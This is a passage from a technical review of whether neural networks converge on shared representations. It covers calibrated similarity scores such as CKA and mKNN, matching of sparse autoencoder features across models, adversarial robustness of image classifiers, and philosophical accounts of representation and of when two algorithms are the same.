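The hypothesis also doesn't specify which transformations are permitted. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates it as convergence "up to some transform" and mentions shifts, scaling and rotation as the usual candidates. Yao and colleagues argue that whether the hypothesis is true depends on which transformations are chosen. If we permit every invertible linear map, convergence on a small test set is nearly trivial. If we permit only shifts and rotations, models must agree on absolute distances, which models with different widths and objectives generally cannot do. The scores researchers use fall in between, close to permitting rotation and uniform scaling, but nothing in the hypothesis determines that choice.

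### Subtracting chance

Two unrelated networks can have a high CKA. This happens, for example, when both have random activations and far more units than there are test inputs. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so in each network every input is similar only to itself. The two networks' tables of similarities between inputs therefore match, and CKA is close to 1.

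Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. For unrelated activations, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to layer width divided by the number of inputs. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, regardless of width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

Depth can also inflate raw scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs to choose from, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Bigger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their raw scores could rise even if they were no more alike than small ones.

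The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose is to shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, recompute the highest score over all layers, and repeat this many times. They take as a threshold the score that only 5% of the results exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.375.

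They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 of the captioned Wikipedia images. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one set of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mKNN with k = 10 it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives most weight to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are.

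Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. The group regards it as a refinement, not a refutation, and the original evidence did rest mainly on neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had reported only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA. The trend that calibration removed had never been their main evidence, and the remaining correlation of 0.45 is still a weak trend.

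### Neighbours, trees and distances

mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, so comparing the two scores mixes two differences. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them with a global score that ignores exact distances. The score is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs, each network's tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common.

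In the example above, the tree for network A links cat to dog, dog to horse and horse to bus. Network C has the same tree, so A and C score 1 although their CKA is only 0.28. Network B links horse to cat, cat to dog and dog to bus, so it shares one of its three links with A.

You et al. used the same 204 pairs of models and the same kind of calibration. Every pair scored significantly above chance on both mKNN and tree overlap, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

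They then also required the distances to match. They rescaled the distances in each network to a common scale and gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log(d/d′)|/τ), where d and d′ are its lengths in the two networks. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one network, its weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

| Strictness τ | Local score, as share of its unweighted level | Global score, as share of its unweighted level |
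|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. The rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, at both scales, and this is more informative than the fall itself. You et al. conclude that models converge on local and global relations, and much less on distances.

The local half of this conclusion is better supported than the global half. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided that no two distances are equal. In network A, those links make up the whole tree. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models tested on 2,047 inputs, they found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures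 agreement on the single nearest neighbour, which would explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate clusters of neighbours, did overlap more than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with size.

The vision and language models differ in which pairs of inputs are relatively far apart, not just in how they scale distance. If only the scaling differed, a single curve, such as one that compresses long distances, would convert one network's distances into another's. CKA would then fall even though every neighbour and every tree stayed the same. In these models, the best-fitting curve explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did (a median of about 0.1% of the mismatch or less).

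### The choice of layer

Shi and colleagues also challenged the finding that convergence disappears for global measures, objecting mainly that Gröger and colleagues take the highest score over all layers before calibrating it. This order is harmless for mKNN, because every pair of layers has the same chance level, but for CKA the chance level varies between pairs. Shi and colleagues give it as √(P₁P₂)/(m − 1), where m is the number of inputs and P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two layers' activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.01 for two layers that each have an effective dimension of 10, and about 0.1 for two that each have an effective dimension of 100.

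The threshold for the maximum depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the best real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20. A larger model has a best score of 0.60, but another layer with a high effective dimension raises its threshold to 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.375 for the small model and 0.27 for the larger one, so the larger model looks less similar even though its best-matching layer may have improved.

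To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues measured how CKA between language models and vision models changes with the language model's size, in four language model families. A trend of 1 means CKA always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
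| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the largest chance level. For the last three, Shi and colleagues could forecast that level from the features of single models. The trend vanished or reversed where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, but it survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

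That seems a fair conclusion, but it doesn't restore the original claim. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The explanation is also incomplete. If the only problem were using one layer's chance level to correct another layer's score, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum should help. Shi and colleagues predicted that this would preserve the trend for LLaMA-1, but the trend was −0.88.

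In one model family at one depth, a routine data-processing choice reversed the rise in shared neighbours, which had survived every calibration. This is awkward for both sides. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before scaling each vector to length one. Without this step, a few units with very large activations can dominate all the distances. With it, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, after subtracting the average score for shuffled captions. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Bangachev and colleagues likewise found that subtracting the average activation and normalising the vectors consistently raised the similarity between models.

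### Larger test sets

Most of these results come from about a thousand images, and the number of images affects what counts as a neighbour. Among a thousand images, the nearest one to a dog on a beach may be the only other dog on a beach, so both models will pick it. Among millions, there are many dogs on beaches, and the models must agree much more finely to pick the same one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compared a vision model and a language model on sets of up to 15 million captioned images. In some of its examples, each model found a better match in the larger set, but the two models no longer picked the same one. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper found overall that mKNN collapses on larger sets unless k grows in proportion, and took this as evidence that the shared structure is coarse.

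Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. On the larger set, the models share a smaller fraction of their neighbours, but less of that overlap is due to chance.

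When k was a fixed proportion of the test set, the score was nearly the same whether k was 10 or 100. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale. A report of neighbour overlap thus has to give both k and the size of the test set. The result does not show that the shared structure is finer than *Back into Plato's Cave* suggests.

The overlap barely changed between copies of Pythia trained from different random seeds, fell slowly between pairs of vision models, and fell fastest between vision and language models. Agreement on fine distinctions is therefore better established for networks that share a training recipe than for networks that learned from different kinds of data.

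### What vision and language models share

The best-supported claim about vision and language models tested on captioned images is that they agree more often than chance on which inputs are near each other. Measured by mKNN, the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. On the set of 256 images, a typical pair of models had fewer than one in ten neighbours in common. It is less certain whether agreement increases as models improve. It did increase across the families that Gröger and You and their colleagues studied, with the original processing of the activations, but the BLOOMZ result is a reason to think it may not with different processing.

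Agreement on distances is much weaker, and most of it disappears under stricter tests. Under CKA, the evidence that representations converge with scale depends on how researchers choose layers and correct for chance, so neither the Platonic claim nor its denial is firmly supported at the global level.

All these scores are averages over particular inputs, and they depend on which inputs are chosen. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors for search and comparison) agree more about common English words than about rare ones. A high average could therefore hide disagreement about things that seldom appear in the training data. Shuffling the captions rules out agreement between unrelated inputs, but not agreement that untrained networks would also show, and it cannot establish that either network uses the similarities they share.

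## Agreement in features and concepts

Two networks can arrange the same inputs in similar patterns without sharing a concept. Two image classifiers might both place photographs of chanterelles, an orange mushroom, close together and far from photographs of puffballs. CKA between the networks would be high even if one grouped the chanterelles by the ridges under the cap and the other by colour.

To show that both networks have the concept of a chanterelle, we would need to find a feature in each that marks chanterelles. The two features would also have to agree on what counts as a chanterelle, even when the networks are shown unfamiliar things such as the jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous orange mushroom. If one network's feature detected ridges and the other's detected colour, the two would appear to match perfectly on any set of photographs without orange look-alikes. Both networks would also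 have to use the feature in the same way, so that removing it stops both of them from labelling a chanterelle "edible".

### Finding a matching feature

Single units are a poor place to look for features, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It computes

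h = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = W′h,

where x is an activation vector, h is a much longer list of numbers called latents, and σ sets most of those numbers to zero. Training adjusts W, b and W′ to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x while only a few latents are active at a time. Each latent has its own column in W′, which is a direction in the activation space. Researchers work out what a latent stands for from the texts that activate it most. One autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M turns 768 activations into 32,768 latents, and latents of this kind respond to things like percent signs or adverbs such as "often".

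In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) looked for matching latents in pairs of related language models, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Google's Gemma. They ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose most activating words had nothing in common, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

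Each model has its own activation space, so Lan and colleagues compared how the surviving features lie relative to one another. For middle layers of two sizes of Gemma 2, a similarity score that permits linear maps was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. A score based on the distances between features was lower, at 0.195, but still far above its random level of 0.0004. Groups of features on one topic also tended to be arranged similarly across models. For emotion words in the two Pythia models, the linear score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For country names in the two Gemma generations, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

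The gap between real and shuffled pairs is good evidence that the matching finds real similarities, but this evidence covers only the fifth of the features that survived the filter. Lan and colleagues accept that many features are specific to one autoencoder.

Some of the mismatch may come from the autoencoders rather than the language models. To check this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Only 42% of latents met this standard.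 For Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder of 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest available partner responded to characters inside longer words. An older type of autoencoder gave more overlap, and earlier studies of small autoencoders of that type had found over 90% of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

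The matching procedure found partners for fewer than half of the latents, even though both sets came from the same model, Pythia-160M. So if a similar procedure matches 20% of the features of two different models, we cannot conclude that the other 80% are missing from one of them.

Unmatched features may be present in a different form. Suppose one autoencoder describes part of the activation space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no feature passes the 0.7 threshold.

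In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Under a looser matching rule that compares only decoder directions, features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they spanned much the same low-dimensional subspace each time. They also tended to concern spelling more than meaning. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

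Too little training data can also hide matches. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for a Gemma 2 model with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). Only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the 5-million-token autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same features.

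Newer methods train one dictionary for several models, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. In a crosscoder, each model or training stage has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one set of latents. If a latent's decoder vector is long for one model and close to zero for another, the feature is specific to the first. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder to follow one model through its training.

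Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The dictionary captured an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activations when each model used it alone, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. The activity of its latents also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as that of latents trained separately and matched afterwards.

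Some of this agreement is built in, because training requires the models to activate the same latents for the same text. Ognev and colleagues therefore also let each model select its latents independently. An earlier method called SPARC had the most strongly correlated latents under joint selection but fell behind SharedSAE under independent selection.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that earlier shared dictionaries align concepts only by index. Latent 500 has the same number in every model, but each model has its own encoder and decoder for it. SharedSAE also has separate encoders and decoders, so the objection seems to apply to it too. But Ognev and colleagues found that latents computed from one model's activations can reconstruct another's, capturing 74.9% of the variance on average, which partly answers the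 objection. They claim to have shown only that these particular models can share a dictionary, and they treat broader hypotheses about convergence as background.

### Applying a feature to unfamiliar things

A feature that matches well on ordinary text or photographs may behave differently on new kinds of input. The clearest examples come from comparing image classifiers with people. Classifiers and people agree about most photographs, including many noisy or unusual ones. But an attacker who can calculate how a classifier's output depends on each pixel can make tiny changes to a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a car, while a person still sees a dog. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. In the standard test, no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

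Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, use these pictures to distinguish agreement in most cases from agreement in all cases. Checking for the latter requires actively searching for disagreements. They also note that adversarial examples for one network often fool other networks but have no comparable effect on people. Networks can therefore agree with one another about pictures on which they disagree with people, so convergence between networks is weak evidence of convergence with people.

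Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that part of the mismatch comes from how classifiers learn. A classifier normally receives each picture as one fixed grid of pixels, while a person sees an object through a stream of views that shift as the eyes move, with much of each view blurred. Their classifier therefore receives four copies of a picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. It also combines separate predictions from several layers, because they had noticed that when an attack changes the final label from dog to car, the features in intermediate layers remain mostly dog-like.

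This classifier had not trained on any adversarial examples, but it correctly labelled about 72% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and about 48% from CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The changes that fooled it often made sense to people because they added visible traits of the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will also resist attack.

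A stronger attack weakened both the result and the proposal. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the random noise and the method of combining layers had made it hard for the original attack to find pixel changes that would fool the classifier. They designed pictures to fool a simpler version that averaged the layers' guesses, averaging the effect of pixel changes over many draws of the noise, and then tested those pictures on the real classifier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89% on unaltered pictures to 11% under attack, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 64% to 14%. The classifier did respond to meaningful-looking changes, but this had not made it robust.

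The classifier's reported accuracy under the first version of this attack was close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that a programming error had allowed changes up to 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error. With the proper limit and a larger version of the classifier, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He also showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled the classifier, which labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Most of the audience made the same mistakes when choosing from a short list of labels.

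If an attack changes people's judgment of a picture in the same way as the classifier's, it has not revealed a difference between their concepts. The standard test assumes that changes this small never affect people, so it may overstate the disagreement. But two pictures are too few to show how often people and the classifier are fooled in the same way, and only some of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found looked meaningful. Multi-resolution training seems to make some of a classifier's errors more like ours, but a strong attack can still make it mislabel most pictures.

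These experiments test the network's output label, and a wrong label doesn't prove that the network lacks a suitable feature. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's example, the intermediate layers still had features appropriate to a dog after the output had changed to "car". Zhang and colleagues attacked the combined predictions of several layers, and their success suggests that an attacker can disrupt those features too.

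### The disjunction problem

When a network labels an altered picture of a dog as a car, it may be making a mistake about cars, or it may be correctly applying a different concept, "car or any picture with a certain faint pattern". The problem of deciding between these interpretations is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second concept.

Jerry Fodor raised the problem in 1987 against the idea that a mental state represents whatever causes it. If that were so, a state caused by both cows and badly lit horses would represent both, and an animal in that state could never be mistaking a horse for a cow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that even in good light, causation alone doesn't determine what the state represents, because the cow, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all help to cause it.

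An influential reply, associated with Ruth Millikan, ties what a state represents to its function. If the state evolved because responding to cows helped the animal's ancestors, then it represents cows, and its response to a horse is an error. Donald Davidson's story of Swampman challenges this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no evolutionary past, so on the simplest version of the theory its thoughts are not about anything. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the moment of creation, but argues that the duplicate's states acquire content once it starts learning from success and failure. On Shea's view, a neural network could also have states with content, since it gets its internal states from training.

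This helps only if the training history distinguishes between the possible contents. Suppose every orange, funnel-shaped mushroom in a classifier's training photographs was a chanterelle. "Chanterelle" and "orange funnel" would then fit the classifier's past successes equally well, and more photographs from the same wood would not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar limit for sparse autoencoders. If two features always occur together in the activations, reconstructing those activations is not enough to separate the features reliably without further assumptions.

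A photograph of a jack-o'-lantern mushroom would distinguish between the two candidates, but we would still have to decide whether a wrong answer is an error or a sign of a different concept. With people, we can ask whether they would change their answer after a better look. If a picker calls a jack-o'-lantern a chanterelle from across a clearing but changes her mind when she sees the underside, she has made a mistake. If she inspects it closely and still calls it a chanterelle, she probably means something else by the word. We can try something similar with a classifier by giving it a sharper picture, although a picture that looks better to us may not be better for the classifier.

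*The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends studying what later parts of a system do with a state. This can rule out some candidates for what the state represents. For example, if the mushroom feature feeds into a warning about poison, that counts against reading it as a mere colour detector. This method doesn't always give a unique answer, because two candidates can call for the same action in every case the system has met.

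### Using a feature in the same way

Researchers can often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers remove or change the feature and check whether the output changes.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a number of stable features from their GPT-2 autoencoders or four times as many unstable ones, since unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. In this case, the features that different seeds agreed on also mattered more to the model.

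In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that agreement between different language models is less encouraging. They studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 800 multi-step or multiple-choice problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem and compared them across all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. They set aside the two largest models to check the effect of scale.

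| Comparison | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Hard problems (0 to 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (10 to 14 of 14 models correct) | 0.830 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang defined a model's decision point as the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity dropped by more than 0.40 after this point in 89 of the 91 pairs. They infer that models take in a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

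The drop may have a simpler cause, which is that these models divide text into tokens differently. Late layers prepare the next token, so their activations could diverge even if the models' reasoning were the same. The figure of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the same paper reports for deep layers. The two averages presumably cover different layers or pairs, but the size of the drop is unclear without knowing how they differ.

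The models' activations were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. The same was true of the two largest models and of four models that had not been through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems, attention spreads more evenly over the words of the question, which reduces the differences between models. Attention was more spread out on harder problems in the six models they checked, but this is only a correlation.

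Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They formed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing. On commonsense problems, CKA differed by only 0.007 between hard and easy problems. The general pattern therefore depends mostly on the science and misconception questions.

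Usama and Chang tested causal use for only one piece of information, whether the model was about to answer correctly. They trained a probe to read this from one model's activations, and it was right 66% of the time when applied to another model. They also removed the directions that the probe relied on from a model's activations and measured how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. On problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed, with a range of 3% to 7% across the eight models tested. They conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

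This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A probe that always gave the more common answer would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared information adds only about three percentage points of accuracy. A linear probe also needs one weight for each unit, and the paper does not explain how to transfer a probe between models with different numbers of units. The figure of 1.5% must rest on very few answers, because if all 14 models took part, there were 70 answers, and 1.5% of 70 is about one. Usama and Chang acknowledge that the small number of problems limits this test.

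The choice of property matters even more. A direction that predicts success may reflect the problem's difficulty, and a model could reach its answer without using that direction. The features most likely to affect an answer are those that represent the problem's content, such as the quantities in a sum. Usama and Chang did not test whether models share those features or use them in the same way. Removing single attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information between words, changed up to 63% of answers in one model, but removing a head affects much more than any one feature.

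In the paper, models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Chance can inflate CKA in wide layers, but it does not explain the overlap in nearest neighbours. Untrained models shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours and trained models shared 44%, whereas unrelated activations would share less than 1%. The untrained models probably agree because a transformer gives similar activations to similarly worded problems even before training.

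Training lowered the overall similarity between the models, which Usama and Chang take as evidence that training makes models diverge. The models could still have gained common features, because average similarity can fall while agreement on a few important distinctions rises. The result is also consistent with the finding that strong trained models resemble each other more than weak ones do. But the result means that a high similarity score between two trained models is poor evidence that they learned the same thing unless we know the score for untrained models of the same design.

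These results all come from one preprint on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and other groups would need to replicate them before anyone relies on the exact figures.

A more direct test of shared use would remove matching features from two systems and compare the effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sets a standard for this test using two autoencoders trained on the same image network. The experimenter removes a feature from one autoencoder and records how the network's output changes over a set of images, then does the same with the matching feature from the other. The match passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, if removing a "wheel" feature shifts the output by 10 units, removing its match must produce a shift that differs from the first by at most 5 units, counting differences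 in both direction and size. Two different language models have no common output space at this level, so a similar test would have to compare their answers, perhaps after removing from each model the feature for a quantity in the question.

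## What makes two algorithms the same

Two networks could share features, and even depend on them to the same extent, but combine them in different steps. To tell whether they implement the same algorithm, we need a rule for when two procedures count as the same.

Sorting programs show why such a rule is hard to find. Insertion sort keeps a sorted list and inserts the remaining items one at a time. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, it starts with 4 and produces 2 4, then 2 3 4, then 1 2 3 4. Mergesort treats each item as a sorted list of length one and merges neighbouring lists in pairs. Given the same input, it produces 2 4 and 1 3, then merges these by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items.

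There are also two ways to write insertion sort, because the program can compare each new item with the sorted list from the left or from the right. To insert 1 into 2 3 4, the left-hand version makes one comparison and the right-hand version makes three. Whether any of these programs count as the same depends on the description:

| Description of the procedure | The two versions of insertion sort | Insertion sort and mergesort |
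|---|---|---|
| Returns the items in order | Same | Same |
| Combines sorted lists into longer ones until one is left | Same | Same |
| Adds single items to one growing sorted list | Same | Different |
| Compares particular items in a particular order | Different | Different |

The second description fits insertion sort because adding an item to a sorted list amounts to merging the list with another of length one.

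Every correct sorting program is the same algorithm under the coarsest description, even one that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. Under the finest, a program differs from a copy with one variable renamed. Sohail and Ali list four kinds of equality, from fine to coarse: the same text, the same syntax tree (the program's parsed structure), the same compiled instructions and the same function. Renaming a variable changes only the text, while reversing the order in which a program adds two squares changes everything except the function. Many programmers would group the two versions of insertion sort together and keep mergesort apart, but none of the four kinds of equality does this.

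### No single equivalence relation

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than merely compute the same function. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no satisfactory definition exists, even for ordinary programs that run one step at a time without randomness or outside input.

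Part of their case is that competent people disagree about when two algorithms are the same. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The pair 48 and 18 becomes 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, going from 48 and 18 to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, where it stops because 6 divides 12. Another version keeps the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. The nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so this version goes straight to 18 and 6. Mathematicians call all of these the Euclidean algorithm, but they pass through different numbers, and a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide can carry out only the subtraction version.

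The same person may also consider two programs the same algorithm for one purpose but not for another. Suppose one program's output is a long string that a second program needs as input. We can store the whole string, or save memory by rerunning the first program each time the second needs another character. A person with plenty of memory and time may regard this choice as a detail, but will treat the two versions as different algorithms when either is short.

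Even for one person with one purpose, chains of small changes pose a problem. An equivalence relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each by insertion and then merging them. Whether he uses stacks of about four papers or about five hardly seems to matter. But stacks of one paper give pure mergesort, and a single stack of all the papers gives pure insertion sort. Anyone who accepts every small step has to accept that these are the same algorithm. A similar chain connects insertion sort to quicksort, because programmers often use quicksort until only short stretches of a list remain unsorted, then finish those with insertion sort. For lists of a fixed length, the two chains together would make all three methods one algorithm.

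This is an argument from examples, not a mathematical proof, and one can resist it by drawing a line somewhere in the chain. Precise equivalence relations exist. Blass and colleagues use "behavioural equivalence" for one that requires two programs to have the same internal states and the same transitions between them, which is stricter than requiring the same output. They object that it separates the versions of Euclid's method. Any sharp line will conflict with somebody's judgment about nearby cases, but the same is true of "heap" and "bald", which are still useful words. The argument rules out a single relation that serves every purpose, but a researcher can still choose a relation for a particular purpose and state it. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) made a related point earlier in the title of their reply to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

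### Strong equivalence

If the purpose is to explain how a particular system works, the system itself may determine the right level of detail. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn developed this idea for models of the human mind. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it produces the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if it also produces them by the same steps. Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, describes these steps in terms of the system's functional architecture, the basic operations from which it builds everything else. An operation is basic if the system carries it out without passing through further representations.

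Every algorithm relies on a set of basic operations. For example, binary search finds a name in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the possibilities. A machine that can only fetch an item when given its name cannot run binary search directly, because it cannot locate the name at the halfway point. A programmer could build the missing operation out of others, but Pylyshyn would then say that the algorithm runs on the emulated machine, not the original one.

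On this view, whether the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method are the same algorithm depends on the machine. They differ on a machine with a built-in remainder operation, because one step of the division version replaces several steps of the subtraction version. On a machine that can only subtract and compare, the natural way to get a remainder is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions are the same.

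It is difficult to find out which operations are basic. Psychologists look for intermediate states by asking people to think aloud, recording their eye movements and measuring how long they take. Any sign of an intermediate state shows that an operation is not basic. Pylyshyn describes how psychologists explained children's seemingly random subtraction mistakes by breaking the task into many small rules. Failing to find an intermediate state proves little, however, because a cleverer experiment might reveal one.

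Pylyshyn adds two tests. One is complexity equivalence, which requires, roughly, that the model and the person find the same inputs more demanding. Timing could distinguish our sorting programs. Insertion sort from the right makes 999 comparisons on 1,000 items already in order and 499,500 on the same items in reverse order, while mergesort makes about 5,000 in either case. The other test is cognitive impenetrability, which says that a basic operation should not change in response to what a person believes or wants, because the theory uses basic operations to explain how beliefs and goals affect behaviour. Pylyshyn concedes that the two tests might pick out different levels.

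*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the usual evidence cannot decide between computational models of the mind unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state. Researchers who study neural networks are in a better position because they can record and alter every internal state, and they know the basic operations, which are mostly multiplications and additions. But at that level of detail, almost any two trained networks would count as running different algorithms. Researchers therefore have to describe the algorithm in larger steps and then check that the network really carries out those steps.

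### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by intervening on both in parallel. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two, stores the result and then adds the third. The test has four steps.

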